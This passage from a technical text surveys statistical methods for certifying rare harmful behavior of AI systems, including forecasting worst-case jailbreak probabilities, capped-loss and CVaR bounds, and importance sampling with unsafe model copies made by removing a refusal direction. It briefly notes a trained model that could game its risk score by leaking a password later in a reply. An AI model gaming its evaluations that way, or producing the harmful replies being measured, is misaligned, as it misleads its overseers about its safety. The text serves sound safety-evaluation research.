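Another approach is to assume that the largest losses continue a pattern in the smaller ones. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) does this for cyberattacks. There are too few catastrophes to test directly whether their costs follow a power law, so the paper combines them with smaller losses at single companies, which it calls "kittens". It assumes that both come from one distribution, finds that this distribution could plausibly be a power law, and considers what that implies for losses of $100 billion or more.

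For language models, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a method that can work even when a test contains no harmful reply. They use the probability q that a given query draws a harmful reply, which is informative even when it is small. The aim is to forecast the highest q among a large number of deployment queries from a much smaller test:

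1. Draw m test queries and estimate q for each.
2. Convert each q to a score z = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Treat the highest as one that a share 1/(m + 1) of all queries would exceed, the next as one that a share 2/(m + 1) would exceed, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares as a function of z.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there is the forecast for the riskiest of n deployment queries.

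Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a straight line, because for many distributions the logarithm of the share above z is nearly linear in z once z is high enough.

Suppose the line gives q = 0.0001 for the riskiest query in 100 and q = 0.001 for the riskiest in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then multiplies −ln q by three-quarters, so the forecast is about 0.006 for the riskiest in 10,000 queries and 0.02 for the riskiest in 100,000.

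Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful reply, which takes little compute but misses other harmful replies. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 percent of the time. It was too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a method that fitted a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

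An error of less than a factor of ten is impressive for such small tests, and a developer could use the forecast to decide where to look for problems. But the forecast isn't an upper confidence bound, and if used as one, it would have coverage of about 66 percent in these experiments. It also can't replace a cap on the loss, because it predicts the probability of harm on the worst query but not how severe the harm would be.

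Jones and colleagues note two further limits. They studied deployments with at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and they drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution. Real attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The forecast also varies by chance because it depends on only ten scores.

Angell and colleagues estimated q with importance sampling, which removed the need to choose a specific harmful text. They randomly assigned 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded queries to evaluation and used the other 70 percent to stand in for deployment. The evaluation queries gave a good approximation of the chance that the worst deployment query would exceed a given level of risk. However, this was an easy test of extrapolation because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, which contained a rewording of nearly every deployment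 query.

### When a rare kind of input is missing

If a test of the running example includes no loss of 1,000, its ten highest losses are all 1. Any line through them predicts that the highest loss in deployment will also be 1, however many episodes there are. The losses of 1 give no information about the different kind of event that causes a loss of 1,000.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyzed when the method of Jones and colleagues fails in this way. They showed that for many distributions the error is approximately

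$$\text{forecast}-\text{highest deployment score}\;\approx\;T+C-G .$$

T is chance variation in the highest scores. Apart from its scale, it has the same distribution for every model, and with ten scores it makes the forecast slightly too high on average. C comes from curvature in the tail. If the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, C is negative and the forecast is too low; if it is lighter, the forecast is too high. G is positive when deployment contains a rare, risky kind of input that was absent from the test by chance, and it always lowers the forecast.

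Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real messages to ChatGPT that the dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic. The score was the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They used eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, and repeated each forecast 200 times with new random samples.

For all eleven models, the median forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the actual highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. The 246-fold underestimate was for the largest Gemma model, but the error didn't rise or fall steadily with model size in either family. These results cover one score and one collection of prompts, and they don't show whether missing kinds of prompt or curvature made the forecasts too low.

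The direction of the error can also change with the size of the test, so evaluators can't correct the method by adding a fixed safety factor. For a similar score on the smallest Qwen model, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000. The deployment set was ten times as large as the test set in each case. Schwarzer and Niekum suggest that the forecasts were too high because the scores approach a maximum while the line continues past it, but their checks didn't confirm this.

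Risk & Insurance reports that problems at outside vendors caused 81.5 percent of insurers' incurred losses in the first half of 2024 but 2.3 percent in the first half of 2026. The underlying report attributed the fall to the absence of a widespread vendor failure rather than to reduced exposure. An analyst who fitted a tail to the 2026 losses alone would have little information about failures that hit many companies at once.

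### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If the scores on common inputs carry little information about the scores on rare ones, no method can forecast the rare scores from common inputs alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

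A model could make its failures more predictable by failing more often. When the researchers trained with an early version of the method and no safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. Their main method prevents this by using only the parts of each adjustment that would lower a risk score.

They tested it in two settings built so that a small test would usually miss a rare, risky kind of input. In the first, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were attacks optimized to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts contained 0.14 such attacks on average, while a deployment set of 891 contained about three. In the second, an agent crossed a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15 percent of the layouts contained many traps. The table gives the factor by which each approach reduced the squared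 forecast error on new passwords or layouts.

| Approach | Password | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Training for predictable failures | about 60 | 14 |
| Training only to reduce risk or raise reward | below 6 | 15 |
| Correcting the forecast without changing the model | below 6 | 6 |

These are squared errors, so a factor of 60 means the typical error fell by a factor of about eight. In the password setting, training also reduced the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude. In the grid, ordinary reward training did just as well on this measure, but training for predictable failures did better once the researchers corrected both forecasts afterward, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for reward training.

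On the toxic prompts, the first attempts damaged the models so badly that most of the replies Schwarzer and Niekum checked consisted of asterisks. They don't count the large improvements in those runs as evidence for the method. A gentler version, designed to change the model as little as possible, reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The trained models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

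These results are promising, but they cover only models of up to 8 billion parameters and narrow risk scores. The training requires examples of the rare inputs, and the new test sets contained the same kinds of input as the training sets. If a kind of attack is missing from both the training and test sets, its probability and severity remain as uncertain as before. A model can also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from trained 4-billion-parameter models for this and found no leaks, compared with 388 leaks from the original model.

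## Certifying capped losses, exceedance rates and quantiles

Without a defensible value for the largest loss or the variance, evaluators have no valid upper bound on the mean loss. They can still certify how often losses exceed a chosen amount and how large the losses below that amount are.

### The capped mean and the exceedance rate

Evaluators choose an amount c before the test and split the mean loss at that point:

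$$\mu=E[\min(X,c)]+P(X>c)\,E[X-c\mid X>c].$$

The first term is the *capped mean*, the average loss when every loss above c counts as c. The capped loss lies between 0 and c however heavy the tail is, so evaluators can use any bound for losses with a known range, with B = c. The *exceedance rate* is P(X > c). Each loss is either above c or not, so the Clopper-Pearson bound applies. If each bound has an error probability of 0.025, both hold together with probability at least 95 percent.

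In the running example, suppose the cap c is 100, or $10,000, and the test finds 99 losses of 1 and none larger. Gaffke's method gives an upper bound of 0.047 on the capped mean, whose true value is 0.0199. The upper bound on the exceedance rate is 0.00037, and the true rate is 0.0001. By these bounds, the average loss per episode is at most $4.70 if losses above $10,000 count as $10,000, and at most 37 episodes in 100,000 have losses above $10,000.

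If an insurer pays everything above c, the capped mean is the operator's expected cost and is useful on its own. Other decision-makers also need the last factor in the formula, the average excess over c when a loss exceeds it. The test does not bound this average, but readers can supply their own value, so people who disagree about the severity of rare disasters can use the same certificate. With an average excess of 900, the mean loss is at most 0.047 + 0.00037 × 900 ≈ 0.38. With an average excess of 9,900, the limit is about 3.7.

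The choice of c matters too. The table gives 97.5 percent bounds on the capped mean for the same test.

| c | True capped mean | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 0.0109 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.0199 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 0.1099 | 0.38 |

The bound on the exceedance rate is 0.00037 in every row because the test contains no loss above 1. A low c gives a small bound on the capped mean but leaves more of the harm unmeasured. A sensible choice for c is the largest loss that the operator could absorb.

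### Severity tiers

If evaluators can name a largest loss for each grade of harm, they can turn rates back into a bound on the mean. Bates and colleagues give an example of such grading for a program that classifies medical scans, with a loss of 100 for missing a stroke and 0.1 for missing a normal result. To bound the mean loss from tiers, evaluators:

1. Define the tiers before the test, with the largest loss in each.
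2. Divide δ among the tiers.
3. Count the episodes in each tier and compute a Clopper-Pearson bound on its rate, using that tier's share of δ.
4. Multiply each bound by the tier's largest loss and add the results.

In the running example, a minor tier might cover losses up to 1 and a severe tier losses from there to 1,000, with an error probability of 0.025 for each. If the test finds 99 minor losses and no severe one, the bounds on the rates are 0.0120 and 0.000369, so the mean loss is at most

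$$0.0120\times1+0.000369\times1{,}000\approx0.38 .$$

One severe loss raises the bound to 0.57. For the same tests, Gaffke's method gives 0.31 without a severe loss and 0.48 with one. Much of the gap comes from dividing δ equally between the tiers. If the severe tier gets 0.045 and the minor tier gets 0.005, the tiered bound without a severe loss falls to 0.32. Tiers are also more practical because graders need only assign each episode to a tier, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

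Extra tiers make the bound looser. With four tiers ending at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and an equal share of δ for each, the bound is 0.50 when no severe loss is observed, because each empty tier adds its own allowance for unseen events. Evaluators can reduce this to 0.45 by bounding the rate of losses above each boundary and multiplying that rate bound by the distance to the next boundary.

Evaluators have to fix the tiers, the grading rules and the division of δ before anyone sees the results. If they try many tier boundaries and keep the lowest total, each attempt raises the probability that the bound is too low. Grading can do as much damage, since moving a single borderline incident from the severe tier to the minor one lowers the bound from 0.57 to 0.38.

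The top tier still needs a maximum loss, which is equivalent to a range cap. An engineered limit may provide one for the losses it controls. Otherwise evaluators can add up the lower tiers and report the top tier's rate separately, as an exceedance rate.

### Bounding a quantile

The q-quantile of the loss is the smallest value such that at least a fraction q of episodes have losses at or below it. In finance it is called value at risk. Evaluators can bound it without a tail assumption because the bound depends only on how the losses rank.

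Let Q be the 0.999-quantile. A single loss falls below Q with probability at most 0.999. The largest of n losses falls below Q only if all of them do, which has probability at most 0.999ⁿ. In general, the largest loss is a valid upper bound on the q-quantile when qⁿ is at most δ, or

$$n\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln q}.$$

For q = 0.999 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.9957/0.0010005 ≈ 2,994.2, so evaluators need 2,995 episodes. For the 0.95-quantile, 59 are enough.

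In the running example, 74 percent of tests with 2,995 episodes contain no loss of 1,000. The largest observed loss is then 1, and evaluators can certify that at least 99.9 percent of episodes have a loss of at most 1. This is true, since the actual share is 99.99 percent, but the other 0.01 percent of episodes account for 91 percent of the mean loss.

Larger tests allow a tighter bound from a lower-ranked loss. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) gives the general rule, which Wilks published in 1941. Sort the losses from smallest to largest and take the kth, where k is the smallest whole number with

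$$\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom nj q^j(1-q)^{n-j}\ge1-\delta .$$

For 10,000 episodes and q = 0.999, k is 9,996, so the bound is the fifth-largest loss. Because k must be a whole number, the error probability is about 2.9 percent instead of 5 percent. The bound would still be 1 if the four largest losses in the test were each 1,000.

A normal approximation is no safer for quantiles than for means. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, warn that the approximation can give bounds that are too low when the data are few and skewed. If a test in the running example happens to include no extreme loss, the normal method puts the 0.999-quantile at about 0.32, although the true value is 1.

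Blatman and colleagues report that Germany's nuclear safety institute introduced Wilks's formula to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. Engineers run a computer model of a reactor 59 times with randomly chosen inputs and use the highest value of an output, such as temperature, as a 95 percent upper confidence bound on that output's 0.95-quantile.

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, object that this maximum varies too much. They drew 1,000 samples of 59 values from a log-normal distribution whose 0.95-quantile is about 28. The sample maximum ranged from 22 to 132. It exceeded the quantile in about 940 samples, close to the expected 952, so the method worked as designed. But two analysts who both applied it correctly could report very different limits. Pál and Makai recommend fixing the safety limit first and counting the runs that stay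 below it, which amounts to bounding an exceedance rate.

### Conditional value at risk

A quantile gives no information about how bad the losses above it are. *Conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst share of losses. Prashanth, Jagannathan and Kolla (2019), in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation*, define it at level β as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=Q_\beta+\frac{E[\max(X-Q_\beta,0)]}{1-\beta},$$

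where $Q_\beta$ is the β-quantile. In the running example, the worst 0.1 percent of episodes consists of one part losses of 1,000 and nine parts losses of 1, so CVaR at level 0.999 is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9. The quantile at the same level is 1.

Bounding CVaR again requires a tail assumption, because CVaR includes the most extreme losses. The mean of the worst losses is never below the mean of all losses, so any upper bound on CVaR is also an upper bound on μ. A useful CVaR bound that was valid for every loss distribution would therefore contradict the 1956 theorem. In the running example, bounding CVaR at level 0.95 is almost the same problem as bounding μ, because every harmful episode falls within the worst 5 percent and CVaR is therefore 20 times the mean loss.

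*Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) gives a bound for quantiles that contains no unknown features of the distribution, but its bound for CVaR requires a light tail. Prashanth and colleagues relaxed this requirement to a known limit on a moment of some order above 1 and up to 2. Their estimator discards losses above a threshold that rises over the course of the sample. The probability of a large error falls exponentially with the sample size, but the rate depends on the unknown distribution, so evaluators can't turn the result directly into an upper confidence bound.

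Holland and Haress (2020), in *Learning with CVaR-based feedback under potentially heavy tails*, assume a finite variance. They estimate the quantile from half the data. In the other half, they set every loss below that quantile to zero, estimate the mean with a robust method such as median-of-means or Catoni's, and divide by the worst share α = 1 − β. Dividing by α also magnifies the error. For the same spread in the tail, estimating the worst 0.5 percent instead of the worst 5 percent takes 100 times as many episodes for the same precision. Their theorem also requires a smooth distribution near the quantile, which the running example lacks. Newer work still needs a moment condition. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) assumes a bounded moment of order between 1 and 2.

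### Tail measures for AI systems

*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) bounds quantiles and CVaR together. The method uses the ranks of the observed losses to compute a lower bound on the share of episodes with losses at or below each observed value. It assigns any probability left above the largest observed loss to an assumed maximum. The bounds hold simultaneously, so evaluators can decide after the test which quantile or tail average to report.

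The assumed maximum loss can greatly change the bound on CVaR without changing the bound on the quantile. Suppose no loss of 1,000 occurs in a test of the running example, so the largest observed loss is 1. Then, with 95 percent confidence, at least 99.97 percent of episodes have a loss of at most 1. If the remaining 0.03 percent are assigned the maximum loss, the bound on CVaR at level 0.999 is about 300 for a maximum of 1,000, about 300,000 for a maximum of a million, and infinite if there is no maximum. The bound on the 0.999-quantile is 1 in all three cases.

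Snell and colleagues tested several such methods on software that detects objects in photographs. They ran 1,000 random trials, using a loss that can't exceed 1. The table compares the best average guarantee for each measure with the actual value on new data.

| Measure | Guarantee | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| Quantile | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| CVaR | 0.419 | 0.207 |

Even with a known maximum, the CVaR guarantee was twice the actual value, while the quantile guarantee was about a quarter too high.

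In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023) used these bounds to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They compared 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries and scored each reply for toxicity with another model. A prompt passed if, with 95 percent confidence, the 0.925-quantile of toxicity was at most 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful replies exceeded the limit on new queries. With that prompt, the chatbot's reply at the 0.925-quantile advised a user to sabotage a roller coaster with a bomb. The most helpful prompt that passed stayed below the limit, and with it the chatbot refused the same request.

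In a second experiment, Zollo and colleagues bounded the median toxicity for queries written to provoke harmful replies. Ordinary queries gave a bound of 0.00078, below the actual median of 0.00083 on the hostile queries. The researchers then reweighted about 40,000 scored ordinary queries to resemble the hostile ones and allowed for uncertainty in the weights. The new bound, 0.01541, was valid but almost 19 times the actual median. A bound on the median doesn't limit the more toxic half of replies, so this result has little bearing on rare harms.

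Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that quantiles often understate tail risk, so they use CVaR instead. Their system generates several replies to each prompt and discards those that an automated scorer rates as too toxic. They use a sample of human ratings to set the cutoff so that the CVaR of human-rated toxicity stays below a target. Although the ratings have a known range, the margin for sampling error comes from a normal approximation, so the guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

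*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested that method with 200 observations on three tasks, two with images and one with text. The target was the mean of the worst 20 percent of losses, on a scale from 0 to 1. Coverage was about 84 percent instead of the intended 90, even though the losses were capped and the tail share was large. The paper's own method had coverage of 92.5 to 95.9 percent. It accounts for every way future losses could fall between the observed ones and rounds each up to the next observed loss, or to the maximum possible loss if none is higher. For the mean over an unlimited number of future episodes, the calculation becomes Gaffke's bound.

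*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) compared 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts using CVaR, here the mean risk score over the worst 5 percent of prompts. Three models, two of them among the 11, judged each reply for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims, and a formula combined their judgments into one risk score. CVaR ranged from 1.69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 8.40 for Llama 3.1 405B. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nearly equal mean scores over all prompts, 0.46 and 0.45, but their CVaRs were 3.50 and 3.78.

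Abhishek and colleagues conclude that averages hide important differences in the tail. Their table gives this only modest support, because ranking the models by overall mean or by CVaR produces the same order, except that those two models swap places. Each tail mean is also calculated from about 45 prompts. The judges' scores run from 0 to 1, and a small constant in the formula keeps the combined risk finite, so the scale itself caps the loss. Abhishek and colleagues caution that the scores are not calibrated estimates of real-world harm.

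### Catastrophes beyond the cap

Critics can object that capped and quantile claims leave out the losses that matter most. Suppose a second system is identical to the running example, except that its rare loss is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000. The mean loss is 0.11 in the running example and 100 in the second system. With c = 100, however, both have a capped mean of 0.0199, an exceedance rate of 0.0001 and a 0.999-quantile of 1, so no number of test episodes would separate them on any of these measures. Pál and Makai make a similar point about reactors, where a 95 percent bound on the 0.95-quantile does not rule out rare violations of a safety limit.

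Defenders can reply that evaluators who publish a capped mean with an exceedance rate are open about what they did not measure. A bound on the mean loss depends just as much on what happens beyond the data, but readers may overlook that uncertainty because it is contained in B or σ. This reply works only if evaluators always report the exceedance rate with the capped mean. In the chatbot experiment, shortening the claim to "toxicity of at most 0.05 with 95 percent confidence" would omit that the limit doesn't apply to the worst 7.5 percent of replies.

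Disclosure also doesn't make a catastrophe acceptable. Lowering the bound on the exceedance rate from 0.00037 to one in a million would take about 3.7 million episodes without an exceedance. Even then, a system that runs a billion episodes a year could cause 1,000 losses above c each year, each of unknown size.

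## Tests that oversample harmful outputs

*Importance sampling* looks like a way to certify a very low rate of severe harm without running millions of episodes. As described earlier, evaluators test a less safe version of the system, which statisticians call the *proposal*, and correct for the change with importance weights. To estimate the harmful behavior rate r, they:

1. Draw n outputs from the proposal.
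2. Score each harmless output 0.
3. Score each harmful output x with its importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x), where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the proposal produce x.
4. Average the n scores.

If h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, the expected score is

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=r .$$

The average is right in expectation when the proposal covers every harmful output, because the proposal's probabilities cancel. For an agent, x is a whole episode. Websites and tools respond the same way to both systems, so evaluators need only the probabilities of the agent's own tokens.

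Oversampling can greatly reduce the number of episodes a test needs. In the running example, a loss of 1,000 has probability 0.0001. Suppose the loss occurs in half of the episodes drawn from a proposal, and each episode with the loss has a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 episodes then have the loss, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4.5 percent of the rate. Direct sampling would need about five million episodes for the same precision.

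### How the weights become heavy tailed

In practice the weights are rarely equal. The weight of a reply is the product of one probability ratio per token, so small differences between the two systems compound. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the logarithm of a 400-token reply's weight has a standard deviation of 2. The weights then follow roughly the same heavy-tailed log-normal distribution that Bates and colleagues used in their simulations, which has a skewness of about 414.

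Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in the reinforcement learning paper *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, wanted to estimate how well a new policy (a rule for choosing actions) would perform, using only records of an old one. In a simulated task of driving a car up a hill, each run had 20 steps and a score between 0 and 1. Over 100,000 runs, the weighted scores averaged 0.191, and the largest was about 316. The largest possible weighted score was about 2.5 billion, because the weighting ratio can be about 3 at each step and the ratios multiply over 20 steps.

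With some proposals, the weights have no upper limit. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) points out that this can happen even when both distributions are normal. Unlimited weights rule out Hoeffding's bound, so the paper instead requires the weights to have finite variance and uses a relative of Chebyshev's inequality. Analysts can calculate that variance from a formula for simple distributions, but for language models they would have to estimate it from the sampled weights, which may not include the largest ones.

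### Estimates from unsafe copies of a model

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to their five open-weight models and 313 StrongREJECT queries. To make an unsafe copy of a model, they compared its average internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference was a direction associated with refusing, which they partly removed while the model wrote its reply.

A copy that is too unsafe generates replies that the original would hardly ever generate, which makes the weights erratic. To keep each copy close to the original, Angell and colleagues blended the two models' probabilities for each token, and they could also have the copy generate only the start of a reply and the original generate the rest. They chose the settings on a tenth of the queries and used the same proposal for every query.

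The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples per query but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, the method could estimate probabilities near 0.0001. At that probability, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful reply 95 percent of the time. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in reply to ordinary questions, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

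The comparison left out queries for which none of the 10,000 direct samples was harmful, which was 82 percent of the queries for Olmo-3-7B. Direct sampling is also imprecise for the rarest harms it finds. One harmful reply in 10,000 gives a 95 percent interval for the probability of harm from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056. The agreement with direct sampling is therefore good evidence that the method works for probabilities of about 0.001 and above, weaker evidence near 0.0001, and no evidence for estimates far below that.

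### When the proposal misses one kind of harm

Suppose an agent deletes a database in 1 out of 100,000 episodes and leaks customer records in 1 out of 10,000, so its harmful behavior rate is 0.00011. An unsafe copy deletes databases in half of its episodes but leaks records in only 1 out of 10 million. Each deletion by the copy has a weight of 0.00002, and each leak has a weight of 1,000.

A test of 1,000 episodes with the unsafe copy produces about 500 deletions and almost certainly no leak. The estimate is then 0.00001, and the normal upper bound is 0.0000105, less than a tenth of the true rate. The evaluators have seen hundreds of harmful episodes with equal weights, so they can reasonably think the estimate is precise. In the one test in 10,000 that contains a leak, the estimate is slightly more than 1, which is impossible for a probability.

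The true standard deviation of a score is about 0.32, but it appears to be 0.00001 in a test without a leak. With direct sampling, the standard deviation is only about 0.01, so this proposal would need about 900 times as many episodes to reach the same true precision, even though it produces harm thousands of times as often.

A common check is to calculate the weights of all the outputs, including harmless ones, and see whether they average 1. Without the leaks, the expected average is 0.9999. The harmless episodes have weights of about 2, so in a test of 1,000 episodes the average varies by about 0.03 from chance alone, and a shortfall of 0.0001 is too small to detect.

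Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, warn about this failure in safety tests of self-driving software. They show that when the system is a black box, general-purpose methods can badly underestimate the probability of a rare event, and standard diagnostics may not reveal the error. The methods they discuss include the cross-entropy method, which Angell and colleagues adapted to choose their proposals. It favors proposals that often produce the harmful outputs already found, so a kind of harm that is never found in the search doesn't affect the choice.

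Arief and colleagues recover an upper bound by assuming, roughly, that if one scenario leads to a crash, so does any scenario that is at least as bad in every respect. A scenario that is no worse in any respect than one the software handled safely must then be safe. They count all remaining scenarios as possible crashes, so the total probability of these scenarios is an upper bound on the crash probability. They can also design a proposal that covers this whole set, because the set's boundary is known. The assumption is plausible for quantities such as the speed of another car, but prompts have no obvious order from mild to severe.

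### Upper bounds from the harmless outputs

Evaluators can get a valid upper bound on r, the probability that the original model's output is harmful, without any limit on the weights. They score each harmless output by its weight and each harmful output as 0, so the score is V = w(x)(1 − h(x)). The mean of V is 1 − r, and because V is never negative, evaluators can compute a lower bound on this mean. Subtracting that lower bound from 1 gives an upper bound on r.

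To get the lower bound, evaluators use the earlier product for nonnegative losses, replacing the loss X with V and fixing the stake t in advance. If they can reject m as too low for the harmless share, they have 95 percent confidence that r is below 1 − m. If the proposal cannot produce some outputs, the mean of V is lower than 1 − r, so the bound still holds but is more conservative.

The idea developed in *off-policy evaluation*, which judges one policy from another's records. Thomas and colleagues wanted a lower bound on a policy's performance. Cutting off large weighted scores can only lower the mean, so they could do this without invalidating the bound. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the cutoff and applied an empirical Bernstein bound to the rest. In the car task, where the average was 0.191, they compared four 95 percent lower bounds.

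| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Anderson (based on the ranks of the scores) | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with a cutoff | 0.154 |

Cutting off large scores is unsafe for an upper bound on harm because it can make the estimate too low. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) solves this by subtracting the largest possible unweighted score before weighting and adding it back afterward. The long tail then consists of large negative scores, and cutting it off is safe because it can only raise the estimate. For a yes-or-no harm, this is the same as estimating the weighted rate of harmless outputs and subtracting it from one.

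Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, call this the mirroring trick and credit it to Thomas and colleagues. The paper extends a betting bound from *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) that needs no maximum weight. Evaluators can check the extended bound at any time, and can change the proposal during the test if they base the change only on earlier results.

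For rare harm, however, the bound is very loose. If half of the unsafe copy's outputs are harmful, V is 0 half the time and about 2 otherwise. With 10,000 outputs and the best stake, t ≈ 0.025, the upper bound on r is about 2.5 percent. Direct sampling of as many outputs gives a bound of 0.03 percent if it finds no harm. The method calculates the harmful share by subtracting an estimate of the harmless share from 1, and the noise in that estimate is much larger than the harmful share itself. Lowering the bound to 0.03 percent when the true rate is 0.01 percent would take about 150 million outputs.

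A less harmful proposal gives a tighter bound. If 1 percent of its outputs are harmful, the bound is about 0.27 percent. The bound is tightest when the proposal is the original system.

Waudby-Smith and colleagues reduce the noise by subtracting a prediction of each result, but they use a number k to limit how much a prediction can count. If evaluators predict that every output is harmless, and k is at least the largest weight, each score becomes 1 − w(x)h(x), which equals 1 unless harm occurs. However, this method lowers the maximum stake. After a test without harm, the bound is about 3(k + 1)/n, so evaluators need to keep the largest weight small.

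### Mixing in the original system

Evaluators can cap the weights by design. For each output, they use the original system with probability a and the unsafe copy with probability 1 − a. Whichever system they use, they compute both probabilities for the whole output, and its weight is

$$w(x)=\frac{p(x)}{a\,p(x)+(1-a)\,q(x)}\le\frac1a .$$

With a = 1/2, no weight can exceed 2. The weighted harm then has a known range, so the empirical Bernstein, betting and Gaffke bounds all apply with B = 1/a.

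The cap on the weight depends on whether evaluators mix whole outputs or individual tokens. Angell and colleagues blended the models token by token, which caps the ratio for each token, but these caps multiply. With equal shares, each token's ratio is at most 2, so the cap on the weight for 100 tokens is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Switching to the original model after 10 tokens would reduce the cap to 1,024, because every later ratio is 1.

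The table compares upper bounds for the agent that deletes databases and leaks records, whose true harm rate is 0.00011. Each test has 10,000 episodes and happens to include no leak. The unsafe copy produces the expected number of deletions, and the original produces none.

| System tested | Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe copy | Normal | 0.00001 |
| Unsafe copy | Betting with harmless weights | 0.025 |
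| Equal mixture | Empirical Bernstein | 0.0017 |
| Equal mixture | Gaffke, or betting everything | 0.0006 |
| Original | Clopper-Pearson | 0.0003 |

Only the normal bound is below the true rate. The best valid bound from the mixture is twice the one from direct sampling, because only half of the mixture's episodes come from the original. In general, a mixture test with no observed harm gives a limit of about 3 divided by the expected number of episodes with the original, or 3/(an), so the episodes with the unsafe copy do not lower the limit.

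No choice of proposal removes this obstacle. For any rate r with (1 − r)ⁿ above δ, the original's outputs can be divided into 1/r groups, each with total probability r. The proposal's probabilities for these groups add up to 1, so at least one group gets probability r or less. If the outputs in that group are the only harmful ones, n draws from the proposal miss them all with probability at least (1 − r)ⁿ, which is the probability for direct sampling. A method that always reported a limit below r after a harmless test would then be wrong with probability above δ. For 10,000 draws, the lowest limit that avoids this is again about 0.0003.

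To certify a lower rate, evaluators have to assume something about where the harm lies. For example, they might assume that the proposal makes every harmful output at least 1,000 times as likely as the original does. Then the weights of harmful outputs can't exceed 0.001, and 1,000 draws without harm limit the harm rate to three in a million. Direct sampling would need a million draws without harm to give the same limit.

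In the example with leaks, this assumption is false, and the bound would be about 0.000013, roughly an eighth of the true rate. The deletions would seem to support the assumption, since the unsafe copy makes them 50,000 times as likely. Evaluators can test the assumption by collecting harmful outputs from other sources, such as incident reports or attacks by hired testers, and computing each output's probability under both systems. A single weight above 0.001 disproves the assumption. Finding none is reassuring only if those sources would have revealed the kinds of harm that the unsafe copy rarely produces.

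### Simulation in stages

Importance sampling needs the probability of each output under both systems, and Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's weights to make the unsafe copy. Eshra and colleagues needed only prompts and replies for their method, RARETRAP, which they used to study very long and very repetitive replies. It divides a rare event into a series of less rare steps:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each reply.
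2. Set a threshold that a tenth of the replies reach, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers that generate the prompts, and reject any change that takes the reply below the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat with higher thresholds until at least a tenth of the replies reach the target length.
5. Multiply the shares from all the stages.

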